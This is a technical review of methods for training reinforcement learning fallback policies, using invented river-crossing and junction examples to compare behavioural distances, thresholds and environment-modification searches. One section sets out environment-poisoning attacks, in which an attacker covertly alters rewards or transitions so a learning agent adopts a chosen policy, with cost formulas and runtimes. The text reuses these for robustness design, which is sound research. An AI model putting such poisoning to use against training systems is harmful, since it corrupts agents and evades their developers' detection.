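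Zahavy and colleagues also point out that when policies visit different states, some of them do better than others under certain rewards, because a policy's value is its visit shares multiplied by the rewards. This is a reason to want varied policies when the task itself may change, but it gives no assurance that a different policy will do better when only the dynamics or observations change, as in Lecerf's proposal.

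### Four ways across a river

An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. A van has to cross a river by one of four routes. On a normal day, the left lane of the bridge has a value of 10, the right lane 9.8, a riverside road 9 and a hill road 7. Two parameters, each between 0 and 1, can change these values. A flood of severity $f$ multiplies the values of the first three routes by $1-f$, and a lane closure $g$ multiplies the value of the left lane by $1-g$. The training environment has $f=g=0$.

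| Route | Normal day | Flood, $f=0.2$ | Flood, $f=0.31$ | Flood, $f=0.5$ | Closure, $g=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, left lane | 10 | 8 | 6.9 | 5 | 9.7 |
| Bridge, right lane | 9.8 | 7.84 | 6.76 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Riverside road | 9 | 7.2 | 6.21 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Hill road | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The main policy takes the left lane. Suppose the distance threshold treats the two lanes as one strategy and the other roads as different strategies.

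If the fallback only has to be different, the best choice is the riverside road, which gives a reward of 9 on a normal day. But it floods along with the bridge, and a flood reduces both rewards by the same fraction, so the riverside road gives less than the bridge at every severity below 1. At $f=0.5$, a van that can choose between the two gets 5, the same as a van with no fallback.

A designer who imagines a flood gets a different answer. The hill road becomes the best route when $7>10(1-f)$, which means $f>0.3$. If milder floods are more likely than severe ones, the optimisation problem selects a flood just above 0.3 and keeps the hill road. Under the old value condition with $\varepsilon=2$, the hill road would have failed, because it pays 3 less than the main policy on a normal day. (A strong similarity penalty might still select it if it were much farther from the bridge than the riverside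 road is, but the flood would play no part in that choice.)

The hill road remains the best choice in any worse flood, so the designer doesn't have to guess the severity exactly. Other fallbacks may depend more on an accurate guess. At the junction, the best policy for a 50% larger collision radius might leave just enough room for that radius and crash if the radius grew by 60%. It would then have the same weakness as the main policy, with a slightly larger margin. A designer might therefore prefer to train the fallback for a somewhat harsher change than the most likely one.

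The lane closure shows why the distance constraint is needed. The right lane becomes the best when $9.8>10(1-g)$, or $g>0.02$. Such a small closure is probably much more common than a serious flood, so without the constraint, which rules out the right lane as a fallback, the van would keep that lane and have no fallback for a flood. No closure of the left lane can produce an acceptable fallback by itself, because the right lane still yields 9.8. A full closure does lower the threshold for the flood, since the hill road then only has to beat the right lane, which it does when $f>1-7/9.8\approx0.286$.

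But the constraint can rule out a very useful fallback that changes behaviour only slightly. If the left lane closes completely and there is no flood, the main policy gets no reward and the hill road gives a reward of 7, while the rejected right lane would give 9.8.

The riverside road can also be a good choice. Suppose roadworks can reduce the value of both bridge lanes by a fraction $b$ without affecting the other routes. The riverside road becomes the best when $10(1-b)<9$ and $9.8(1-b)<9$, that is, when $b>0.1$. If roadworks of that severity are more likely than a flood above 0.3, the optimisation problem also keeps the riverside road. The two methods agree here because the roadworks affect the main route but not the alternative.

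### What the designer has to supply

To use the proposal, a designer needs a space of modifications, a probability for each of them, and a behavioural distance with a threshold.

The space has to record which parts of the environment change together. In the river example, a single number $f$ lowers the value of three routes. Engelen and colleagues use benchmarks with the same structure. In one, a single parameter for wind intensity affects every grid cell that a drone can fly through. To make their worst-case calculations manageable, they let the effect vary separately from place to place. This only adds possibilities, so it is cautious when the aim is to bound the worst case, but it could be misleading in a search for fallbacks. If a flood could hit the bridge but not the riverside road, a severity just above 0.1 would make the riverside road the best route, and the van would again have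 a fallback that floods.

Choosing the space also requires the designer to say what might go wrong, which the similarity penalty does not. If the designer never thinks of floods, the search won't find the hill road. The older approach has remained in use since the thesis. *Diversity for Contingency* (2023) trains extra policies to behave differently, for cases such as a blocked path. When the agent detects that its main policy is doing badly, it backs up a few steps, runs one of the other policies for a while, and then returns to the main one. This requires no model of how the environment works, though the researchers had to set the number of steps by hand.

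Only the order of the probabilities matters, because the problem selects the most likely modification that passes the distance test. The van's designer has to know whether a serious flood is more likely than serious roadworks, but not by how much. That may still be difficult to judge for events that have never happened, and how to assign the probabilities is a separate question.

The distance is still as subjective as it was under the similarity penalty. A threshold that counted the two lanes as different strategies would allow the lane closure again. A designer can also choose fallbacks without using the distance or the probabilities. Lutz and colleagues start from a set of possible MDPs with the same states and actions, and choose a few policies that minimize the largest regret. If the two possible environments are a normal day and a flood of $f=0.5$, the left lane and the hill road together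 have zero regret in both, while the left lane and the riverside road have a regret of 2 in the flood.

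## How can one compute a change that makes another policy optimal?

Lecerf's proposal requires finding an environment in which a different policy is best, which reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding the best policy for a given environment. Researchers have worked on versions of this inverse problem to study attacks on learning agents, calculate how much data an agent needs, and explain an agent's behaviour.

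### Starting from a target policy

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem as an attack. The attacker alters the rewards or transitions during training to make a target policy optimal, so that the agent learns it. The attacker knows the original environment and makes the smallest change that works, to avoid detection. A designer with a candidate fallback $\pi_1$ could use the same calculation to find what would have to change for $\pi_1$ to be optimal.

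The score of a policy is its long-run average reward per step, $\rho(\pi)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$, where $d^\pi(s)$ is the undiscounted share of time in state $s$. If $R'$ and $P'$ are the altered rewards and transitions, and $\rho'$ is the score under them, the attacker solves

$$\min_{R',\,P'}\ \text{cost}(R',P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho'(\pi_1)\ge\rho'(\pi)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every other policy }\pi$$

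The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the target win clearly instead of tying with a rival. (It is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in Lecerf's value condition.)

The original paper changes either rewards or transitions. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted rewards and allows both kinds of change at once. Changing action $a$ in state $s$ then costs

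$$C_r\,|R'(s,a)-R(s,a)|+C_p\sum_{s'}|P'(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)|$$

The total cost can be the sum of these amounts or the largest one. A very large $C_r$ rules out reward changes, which matches Lecerf's rule that $\mu'$ leaves the reward unchanged.

The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ determine whether changing rewards or transitions has more effect per unit of cost. To make a rival action less attractive, the attacker can reduce its reward, which lowers its value by $1/C_r$ per unit of cost. The attacker can also redirect the action from a good state to a bad one, which lowers its value by $\gamma(V_{\text{good}}-V_{\text{bad}})/(2C_p)$ per unit. The 2 appears because the cost counts both the probability removed from the good state and the probability added to the bad one. With both weights at 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a value difference of 5, redirecting lowers the action's value by 2.25 per unit of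 cost, while changing the reward lowers it by 1.

### Checking one state at a time

The problem as written has one constraint for every rival policy. With 100 states and two actions, that is $2^{100}-1$ constraints, too many to list. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. If the target beats each neighbour by at least $\varepsilon$, it beats every other policy by at least $\varepsilon$. There are $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, or 100 in this example.

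To see why, suppose first that some policy scores higher than the target. Then changing the target's action in some single state must also raise its score, by the principle behind the standard policy-iteration algorithm. So a target that scores higher than all its neighbours is optimal. Now take any other policy and change its actions to the target's, one state at a time. Because the target is optimal, these changes can be ordered so that none lowers the score. The last policy before the target differs from it in only one state and is therefore a neighbour, so the original policy scores no higher than that neighbour.

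The lemma assumes that every policy visits every state some of the time. At a real junction, a car that has crossed never returns to the approach, so a designer would have to restart the task after each crossing or use a version of the lemma for discounted values.

### Why rewards are easier to change than transitions

If only the rewards can change, each policy still spends the same share of time in each state. The constraints are therefore linear in the unknown rewards. The problem is convex and always has a solution, so standard solvers reliably find the best one.

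There is even a formula if the attacker leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone. Let $\pi_1^{s\to a}$ be the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$. The attacker lowers the reward for that action by

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi_1^{s\to a})-\rho(\pi_1)+\varepsilon}{d^{\pi_1^{s\to a}}(s)}\right\}$$

Suppose the neighbour scores 0.5, the target scores 0.3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The neighbour's average reward per step has to fall by 0.3. If it spends a quarter of its time in $s$, the reward there has to fall by $0.3/0.25=1.2$. Each neighbour uses only one action that the target doesn't, so the attacker can calculate each reduction separately.

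Changing transitions also changes how much time each policy spends in each state. The constraints then multiply unknown probabilities by unknown shares of time, so the problem is generally not convex. It may also have no solution. For example, if every state and action has the same reward, no change in the transitions can make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues tested a chain of four states where the target policy always moves right. They could always make this policy optimal by changing rewards, but found no solution using transitions alone once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.85.

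Leaving the transitions of the target's own actions alone makes this problem convex too. It splits into one small problem for each neighbour. The general problem needs an approximate method that solves the restricted one repeatedly from different starting points, and it takes much longer:

| What may change | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Any rewards | 0.011 s | 0.83 s |
| Rewards, except for the target's actions | 0.0003 s | 0.62 s |
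| Any transitions | 3.3 s | 157 s |
| Transitions, except for the target's actions | 0.034 s | 1.17 s |

The restriction can make the smallest change considerably larger, but it has an appealing interpretation, in which the fallback performs exactly as it did in training and only the alternatives get worse, as with the blocked path in Kumar and colleagues' forest example. The restricted problem excludes changes that also affect the fallback, such as worn brakes.

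### Every policy is optimal somewhere

The reward problem always has a solution, which helps an attacker but is a problem for a designer, because it means that every deterministic policy is optimal in some environment. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. This works even for a policy that stops the car in the middle of the junction or drives into oncoming traffic. If the designer may change rewards freely, requiring a policy to be "optimal in some imagined environment" therefore excludes nothing. Only the distance constraint remains, so the method again accepts any policy that is different enough.

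Lecerf avoids the simplest form of this problem by keeping the reward fixed, but unrestricted changes to the transitions can have much the same effect. For example, if every action except stopping in the middle of a junction led to a collision, stopping there would be optimal under the original rewards. To exclude such environments, the designer has to restrict $\mu'$ to plausible changes, or at least rank them by plausibility.

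The attacker's cost is a poor substitute for that ranking because it treats every entry in the table as independent. Suppose rain alters 1,000 state-action pairs, each by 0.1. Summing the costs with $C_p=1$ gives 100 for rain and at most 2 for completely redirecting one action in one state, even though that redirection may not correspond to anything that could happen on a road. Taking the largest cost instead of the sum gives 0.1 for rain and 2 for the redirected action, which is more sensible here, but it also gives 1,000 unrelated small faults the same cost as one. The lowest-cost change is the most likely one only if the designer chooses a cost that falls as probability rises.

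### Searching over changes with a meaning

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, try to explain why an agent does something an observer didn't expect. Their program searches a finite list of changes to the environment, all of which a person can understand, for one that would make the agent do what the observer expected.

In one example, a taxi drives to a fuel station before it picks up a passenger. The observer doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel and expects it to go straight to the passenger. The program first removes the walls from its model and retrains the taxi, which still doesn't behave as expected. It then removes the need for fuel and retrains again. Now the taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the observer was probably unaware of the need for fuel.

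A transform is a function that turns one MDP into another, and the program searches for a sequence of transforms after which the trained policy matches the target. Some transforms merge states, for instance by ignoring the fuel level. Others make an action's outcome certain, drop one of its effects, or add or remove a precondition (something that must be true for the action to work). The target only has to specify actions in some states, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues require a complete policy and name partial targets as future work.

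A designer seeking fallbacks would mostly use transforms that make the task harder. For example, adding a precondition could represent brakes that reach −4 m/s² only on a dry road. Such a change affects every relevant state at once. The policy that stops in the middle of the junction becomes a fallback only if some sensible combination of faults makes it the best choice.

The method works with any learning algorithm, including model-free ones, because it uses training as a black box. But it requires a training run for each combination of transforms it tries. If order doesn't matter, ten transforms have 55 combinations of one or two transforms, and 1,023 combinations in total.

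### The nearest environment with a different best policy

The problems so far specify a target policy, but Lecerf's does not. A similar problem arises in work on how much data a learner needs to identify the best policy. In *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, Al Marjani and Proutiere (2021) define an alternative to an MDP as another MDP that shares no optimal policy with it. A learner can be confident in its answer only after collecting enough data to rule out every alternative, and the nearest ones are the hardest to rule out.

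They measure how near two MDPs are by how easily data would distinguish them. For each state-action pair, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the outcomes in the two MDPs, and weight it by how often the learner samples that pair. A change to an action that the learner rarely tries therefore counts as small. This measure suits a designer who is unsure what the training environment is like, but it is little help in judging how likely the environment is to change later.

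#### Why one new action is enough

Al Marjani and Proutiere assume a single optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the original MDP and use discounted values. The gap $\Delta(s,a)$ is the value lost by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to $\pi^*$. They prove that an MDP is an alternative exactly when some single deviation of this kind has become an improvement. That happens when

$$\delta r+\gamma\sum_{s'}\delta p(s')\,V^*(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}p'(s'\mid s,a)\,\delta V(s')-\delta V(s)>\Delta(s,a)$$

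Here $\delta r$ and $\delta p$ are the changes to the reward and transitions of action $a$, $p'$ is its new transition distribution, and $\delta V$ is the change in the value of $\pi^*$. Every term depends either on action $a$ or on the actions that $\pi^*$ takes. Changing anything else adds to the distance without helping to make another policy optimal, so the nearest alternative needs to change only the optimal actions and at most one suboptimal action.

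Suppose the gap is 0.6 and $\gamma=0.9$. Raising the reward for $a$ by more than 0.6 closes the gap. So does redirecting a little under 7% of the action's outcomes from a state worth 2 to a state worth 12, since $0.9\cdot0.067\cdot10\approx0.6$. A change can also lower the main policy's value in $s$ by more than 0.6 while the states that $a$ leads to keep their value. This last kind of change is the one that usually requires a fallback.

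The result doesn't carry over to Lecerf's problem unchanged, because it counts a policy as an alternative even if it differs from the original in just one decision. One decision can determine the whole route at a fork in the road, but the slow crossing at the junction requires a different acceleration at many successive steps, and changing one step would hardly affect the distribution of speeds. Once the designer adds the distance constraint, the imagined environment may have to close the gap for many actions at once.

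#### How hard is the search?

Even without the distance constraint, the set of alternatives can be non-convex, so a search that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck before reaching the best one. In an example by Al Marjani and Proutiere, an action that gives reward $r$ and keeps the agent in its state with probability $p$ has value $r/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a second action that always keeps the agent in its state, the two actions have values 2.51 and 2.50 in one MDP, and 1.02 and 1.00 in another. The first action is best in both, but in the MDP halfway between them its value is 1.69 and the second action's is 1.75, so that MDP is outside the set.

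Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, study a stricter kind of alternative called a confusing model, which must also match the original wherever an optimal policy keeps visiting in the long run. In their example, an agent can drive around either of two circles of five states each. The reward per step is 2 on the inner circle and 1 on the outer circle. In the confusing model, the outer reward is 2.1. An agent that stays on the inner circle can't tell the two models apart.

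A designer of fallbacks needs the opposite of this condition, because a fallback is for cases where the main policy gets worse. In a confusing model, the main policy earns as much as before, and the agent only misses a chance to earn more.

The illustration also shows why changing one action isn't always enough. If each of the five steps on the outer circle gives a reward of 1, a single changed step would have to give more than 6 to raise the average above 2. If no step can give more than 3, at least three of the five have to change.

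Boone and Maillard prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a class of MDPs contains a member that is close enough to the original and has a high enough best average reward. Their proof translates the knapsack problem, in which one must pack enough value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a part of the environment that can either change or stay the same. Its weight becomes the distance that the change adds, and its value becomes the extra reward. Thirty such yes-or-no changes give about a billion combinations, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in every case. Short lists, such as the eight driver settings at the junction, are still easy to search. The proof doesn't cover classes in which every mixture of two permitted MDPs is permitted, and Boone and Maillard leave open whether computing their regret bound is hard for those.

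They also give a practical procedure for a chosen policy. It repeatedly makes the smallest helpful change to one of the policy's own actions and stops when the policy earns at least as much as the original best policy. The resulting environment may not be the closest one to the original that achieves this, but the procedure takes at most as many steps per policy as there are states. Running it on every policy would still take too much computation. With 20 states and four actions, 32,550 policies differ from the main policy in up to three states, and about a trillion exist in total.

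Random sampling can find such a change without going through a list of policies. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Kone and Jamieson keep a probability distribution over MDPs, based on the data so far. Their program draws MDPs from a widened version of this distribution, solves each one, and stops at the first in which the current best policy is not optimal. The learner then uses this "challenger" to choose which states and actions to explore.

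A designer could adapt this by drawing environments from $p(\mu')$ and keeping the first one that passes the distance test. Each fallback would then come up in proportion to the total probability of the environments in which it is optimal, which was the other reading of Lecerf's "most expected" modification. The environment found wouldn't necessarily be the most likely one. This method is slow when few environments pass the test. If one in a thousand does, the designer has to solve about a thousand on average.

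### The tie at the switching point

Suppose a designer changes the environment gradually, starting from the training parameters. At first the main policy is better than the fallback, and eventually the fallback is better. If both values vary continuously, there must be a point in between where they are equal. The nearest environment in which the fallback is optimal is at that point, and there it is worth no more than the main policy. Al Marjani and Proutiere prove a version of this: in the nearest alternative, every action that was optimal originally is still optimal. (Strictly, this MDP lies on the edge of the set of alternatives and not inside it.)

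In the junction example, which uses invented figures, the fast crossing is worth −2 without a collision and −5.9 with one, and the slow crossing, the fallback, is worth −3. If the fast crossing has a collision probability of $c$, its value is $-2-3.9c$, so the two are equal at $c\approx0.256$. If small increases in risk are more likely than large ones, the solution to the optimisation problem built from Lecerf's text is a value of $c$ just above that, where the fallback is worth barely more than the fast crossing. At $c=0.5$ it would be worth 0.95 more.

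The slow crossing is the same policy at either value, so here the tie might seem harmless. But a learning algorithm that trains at $c=0.256$ has no reason to prefer it and may return the fast crossing again. The imagined environment should therefore lie beyond the switching point. The attacker's margin offers a way to ensure this:

$$\max_{\mu'\in\,\mathcal U}\ p(\mu')\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\pi^*_{\mu'},\pi^*_\mu)\ge d,\quad \mathrm{reg}(\mu',\pi^*_\mu)\ge\varepsilon$$

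The second constraint requires that keeping the main policy would lose at least $\varepsilon$ in the imagined environment. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the collision probability at the junction has to be at least 0.385. Neither Lecerf nor Rakhsha and colleagues propose this combination. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ as well as $d$.

The new constraint doesn't remove every tie. The best policy might first switch to a slightly slower version of the fast crossing, which the distance threshold counts as the same strategy, and only later to the slow crossing. At that second switch, the slow crossing ties with that slightly slower version, though the main policy may already be doing badly. To avoid this, the designer would have to compare the fallback with the best policy within distance $d$ of the main one. Changes that come in whole steps, such as losing a brake setting, can skip the tie.

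### From tables to neural networks

The exact methods all use a table of states and actions. Rakhsha and colleagues tested up to 100 states and leave large and continuous environments to future work. Kone and Jamieson tested small problems, including a chain of eight states and a "combination lock" of ten. One draw in their method takes on the order of $S^2AH$ operations for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. With two actions and ten steps, that is about 1,300 operations for eight states and 20 million for 1,000 states. Kone and Jamieson call this a possible bottleneck and suggest extending the method to value function approximation in future work.

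The car at the junction has continuous positions and speeds, so its neighbours can't be listed one by one. Its policy is also a neural network. A program can verify that a policy stored in a small table is optimal, but training a network gives no such guarantee. If the network drives differently in $\mu'$, the cause may be the new environment or just a different random initialization. When two strategies perform almost equally well, small training errors can decide which one the network learns.

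Training also takes a lot of computation. Lecerf and colleagues trained each agent for 300,000 steps, so testing a thousand imagined environments would take 300 million steps. A search can't easily reduce that number by following the behavioural distance, because the distance may stay close to zero until the best policy switches and then jump. The difference in value between two fixed policies changes more gradually, so it can guide the search.

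This suggests an approach that requires less computation when the designer already has a candidate fallback, perhaps from the similarity penalty. The designer can run both policies in the simulator at increasing levels of a disturbance and find the level where the fallback's lead over the main policy passes $\varepsilon$. Running each policy 100 times at each of ten levels takes 2,000 episodes and no training. The test can show that the fallback beats the main policy at that level, but a policy that nobody has trained might beat them both.

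## How should difference in behaviour be measured, and how much is enough?

Both of Lecerf's methods depend on the behavioural distance $M$, and two sensible distances can give different results for which policies are alike. In an example by Fu and colleagues, an agent crosses a 5×5 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of its routes stay close to the diagonal, and a third keeps to the boundary. Most people would say that the diagonal routes resemble each other. But a distance that compares actions is 1/2 between the two diagonal routes and only 1/8 between a diagonal route and the boundary route.

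### Comparing actions

An action-based distance compares the choices of two policies in the same state, then averages over some distribution $q$ of states:

$$M_A=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[D\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

In the grid, $D$ is 1 if the policies choose different moves and 0 if they choose the same one. The diagonal routes meet repeatedly, and their policies choose different moves where they meet, so they disagree at 8 of the 16 states on the two routes. The policies for a diagonal route and the boundary route disagree only at the start, and after that neither enters the other's states. The start counts once for each route.

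A distance based on actions ignores their consequences. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated football team with one idle player at the back. If that player acts at random, the distance is large, even though the team attacks exactly as before. When they added actions to a distance based on states, the average number of distinct strategies among four trained policies fell from 2.7 to 1.0 in a corner-kick scenario with eleven players.

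### Comparing visited states

A second kind of distance compares the shares of time that the policies spend in each state:

$$M_S=\sum_s\left|d^{\pi_1}(s)-d^{\pi_2}(s)\right|$$

The driving experiment applies this formula to the car's speed alone. The formula depends only on whether states are the same, not on how far apart they are. Suppose one car drives at a steady 10 m/s and another at a steady 10.1 m/s. If the program sorts speeds into narrow enough bins, the formula gives the maximum distance of 2, the same as for cars at 10 and 20 m/s.

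The earth mover's distance corrects this by pairing off the visits of the two policies as cheaply as possible:

$$W=\min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\kappa}\big[\lVert s-s'\rVert\big]$$

Here $\kappa$ ranges over all the ways to pair the visits. The cars at 10 and 10.1 m/s are now 0.1 apart, and those at 10 and 20 m/s are 10 apart. In the grid, the total distance is 5.7 between the two diagonal routes and 11.3 between a diagonal route and the boundary route, which agrees with the intuitive judgement.

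Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use another distance of this type, the maximum mean discrepancy. It turns every state-action pair into a long list of features and compares the two policies' averages. If each policy stays at a single point and the points are $r$ apart, the discrepancy is $\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}}$, where the width $\sigma$ sets the scale. With $\sigma=1$, points 0.1 apart have a discrepancy of 0.10, but points 10 apart and points 20 apart both have a discrepancy of 1.41. The original problem therefore returns if the designer sets $\sigma$ too small. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis keep $\sigma$ fixed, which they list as a limitation of their method.

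#### Order and length

Counting state visits also ignores the order of events. Suppose one delivery robot goes to house A, then house B, then home, while another goes to B first. Without discounting, both spend the same share of time in each place, so $M_S=0$. Counting state-action pairs reveals the difference, because the first robot leaves A for B and the second leaves A for home. This works only if the state contains enough information. A car that brakes and then accelerates can have the same distribution of speeds as one that accelerates and then brakes, even though one may cross in front of an oncoming car and the other behind it.

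Comparing policies by the share of time they spend doing each thing works for episodes of unequal length, but it can't distinguish driving at 10 m/s for 20 steps from driving at 10 m/s for 40. Comparing two trajectories step by step keeps both order and duration, but the designer has to decide how to handle the extra steps of the longer one.

For football, Fu and colleagues list the player nearest the ball at each moment, in order, and remove consecutive repeats. Two policies count as the same if their lists match. This method keeps the order and allows for different lengths, but designing it required knowledge of football. They adopted it after finding that a general measure of how widely the states spread was misleading. Four policies with different passing routes scored 0.0378 on that measure, lower than the 0.0397 scored by four that always passed to the same player.

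#### States that neither policy visits

Two policies can behave identically in the training environment and very differently after a change. For example, two vans both cross the river by the bridge on normal days, but one has learned to take the hill road if the bridge is under water. On normal days $M_S=0$, so a distance threshold would reject that van's policy as a copy of the other, although it is the better policy in a flood.

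Lecerf's condition $M(\pi^*_{\mu'},\pi^*_\mu)\ge d$ doesn't specify in which environment to compare the policies. Measuring the distance in $\mu'$ would detect their different reactions to a flood, but measuring it in the training environment would not.

### Comparing average features

The state of a robot with many joints has too many possible values to count visits directly. Zahavy and colleagues instead describe each state and action by a list of features $\phi$, such as joint positions and velocities, and compare the averages:

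$$M_F=\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert,\qquad \psi_i=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_i}}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

If each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the averages are the visit shares. With fewer features, differences in behaviour can cancel out. A car that alternates between 5 and 15 m/s has the same average speed as one at a steady 10 m/s, so $M_F=0$ if speed is the only feature. Adding squared speed as a feature would distinguish the two cars, because its average is 125 for the first and 100 for the second.

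The units also matter, because recording a position in millimetres instead of metres makes it count a thousand times as much. Learned features avoid some of this manual work. For a standing robot, Zahavy and colleagues measured diversity on the raw features and obtained a score of 1.21 after training with those features and 1.01 after training with learned ones, so the choice made only a modest difference in this case.

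### Training a classifier to tell the policies apart

Kumar and colleagues train a classifier $q(z\mid s)$ that sees a state and guesses which policy $z$ produced it. A policy earns a reward for visiting states that give it away:

$$\tilde r(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

With five equally likely policies, the reward is 0 if the classifier can do no better than chance and at most $\log 5\approx1.61$ if it is certain.

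Any reliable difference, however small, earns the maximum reward. If one car always drives at 10 m/s and another always at 10.1, a good classifier can separate them perfectly, so a larger difference in speed would not increase the reward. Zahavy and colleagues note that the quantity behind this reward is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the policies' state-visit distributions. A classifier that receives one state at a time also has no information about the order of events, so it could not tell the two delivery robots apart.

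### How large should the threshold be?

Fu and colleagues train two policies with no distance constraint, measure the distance between them, and set the threshold to 1.2 or 1.4 times that value. They tried multiples from 1 to 2, and 1.2 and 1.4 worked in all their environments. The threshold is meant to make a fallback differ from the main policy by more than two ordinary training runs differ from each other.

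The recipe assumes that the ordinary runs find the same strategy. In one football scenario, with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, four ordinary runs from different random seeds found 2.7 distinct strategies on average. If the two calibration runs find different strategies, the threshold will be too high. Thresholds also don't transfer between tasks. With the same learned distance measure, Fu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.004 in that football scenario and 0.2 in a combat game.

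A simple calculation gives the threshold a meaning in terms of value. Suppose a change affects only the rewards, which depend on the state and lie between $-R$ and $R$. Value is a sum of visit shares times rewards, so

$$\left|V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2}\right|\le\frac{R\,M_S(\pi_1,\pi_2)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a fallback at a distance of 0.1 from the main policy can beat it by at most 1 point. A designer who wants the fallback to beat the main policy by at least 5 points after some change of this kind needs a distance of at least 0.5. A large distance makes such an advantage possible but doesn't determine which policy will do better. If the change affects the transitions, the visit shares change too, and the bound holds only for the distance in the changed environment.

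A threshold below the maximum also allows mixtures of routes. Suppose a van takes the bridge on 40% of trips and the hill road on 60%, and that these routes have no states in common. Its distance from a van that always takes the bridge is $2(1-0.4)=1.2$. On a normal day the bridge is worth 10 and the hill road 7, so the mixture is worth 8.2. With a threshold of 1.2, an optimiser that allows random choices would therefore choose the mixture over the hill road alone, even though the van would still drive onto the bridge on 40% of flooded days. Lecerf and colleagues discourage this by computing their penalty separately for each episode.

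### Penalty, distance constraint or quality floor

There are three common ways to trade value against difference in behaviour. A similarity penalty reduces the reward for behaving similarly. A distance constraint sets a minimum difference and maximises value within that limit. A quality floor sets a minimum value and maximises difference.

The river example shows how each setting selects a route. Suppose the distances from the left lane of the bridge are 0.3 for the right lane, 1.0 for the riverside road and 1.8 for the hill road (invented figures). The penalty is $\alpha/(M+0.1)$, as in the driving experiment.

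| Fallback | Value | Distance | Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Distance threshold $d$ | Allowed loss $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane | 9.8 | 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.50 | up to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Riverside road | 9 | 1.0 | 0.50 to 5.2 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 1 to 3 |
| Hill road | 7 | 1.8 | above 5.2 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 3 or more |

The designer can directly interpret the settings for the constraint and the floor. The penalty weight $\alpha$ is harder to choose because it depends on the size of both the rewards and the distances. If all the rewards were ten times larger, $\alpha$ would have to be ten times larger too, while $d$ would stay the same.

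A plain weighted sum, value plus $c$ times distance, can also make a route impossible to select, whatever the value of $c$. If the riverside road were worth 8 instead of 9, the sum would select the right lane for $c$ below about 1.87 and the hill road for $c$ above it. A distance threshold of 1.0 would still select the riverside road. So would the penalty in the table, for $\alpha$ between about 1.1 and 2.6, because it falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

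Zahavy and colleagues saw this kind of jump when they trained ten policies for a standing robot. As they varied the weight, the set switched abruptly between good policies with little variety and varied policies that did badly. Fu and colleagues also found a fixed weight inferior to their own method, which raises the weight while a policy is too close to an earlier one and lowers it otherwise. In the three-against-one football scenario, their method found three distinct strategies, while a fixed weight found one.

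A distance constraint can lower returns, though. On a simulated humanoid robot, one version of Fu and colleagues' method produced four policies in sequence, with returns of 4,864, 3,747, 3,092 and 2,333. A quality floor at 90% of the first return would have rejected the last three. Fu and colleagues deliberately accept the lower returns, because a floor can exclude strategies with quite different returns.

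### Two ways to build a quality floor

Kumar and colleagues call their method SMERL, for structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning. One network represents all the policies and takes the policy's number $z$ as an extra input. The reward at each step is

$$r(s,a)+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi_z)\ge R^*-\varepsilon\big]\,\tilde r(s)$$

where $R(\pi_z)$ is the policy's return and $R^*$ is the return of an ordinary agent trained beforehand. The bracket is a gate, equal to 1 for near-optimal policies and 0 for others. Above the floor, the reward is again a weighted sum, so the designer has to choose both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. In their main robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues used $\alpha=10$ and allowed a loss of 10%.

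DOMiNO, the method of Zahavy and colleagues, has a weight that adjusts itself:

$$\max\ \text{diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi_i}\ge\alpha V^*\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the required fraction of the best value, for example 0.9. The first policy learns only the task, and its value is used as the estimate of $V^*$. Every other policy receives the reward $w\,r+(1-w)\,r_{\text{div}}$, where $r$ is the task reward and $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards the policy for differing from its nearest neighbour in the set. The weight $w$ rises while the policy's value is below the floor $\alpha V^*$ and falls once it is above.

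A floor set as a fraction of the main policy's value only makes sense when that value is positive, an assumption that *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) states in describing DOMiNO. In the junction example, where the main policy is worth −2, a fraction of 0.9 would give a floor of −1.8, which no policy can reach. Setting the floor a fixed $\varepsilon$ below the main policy's value avoids this problem.

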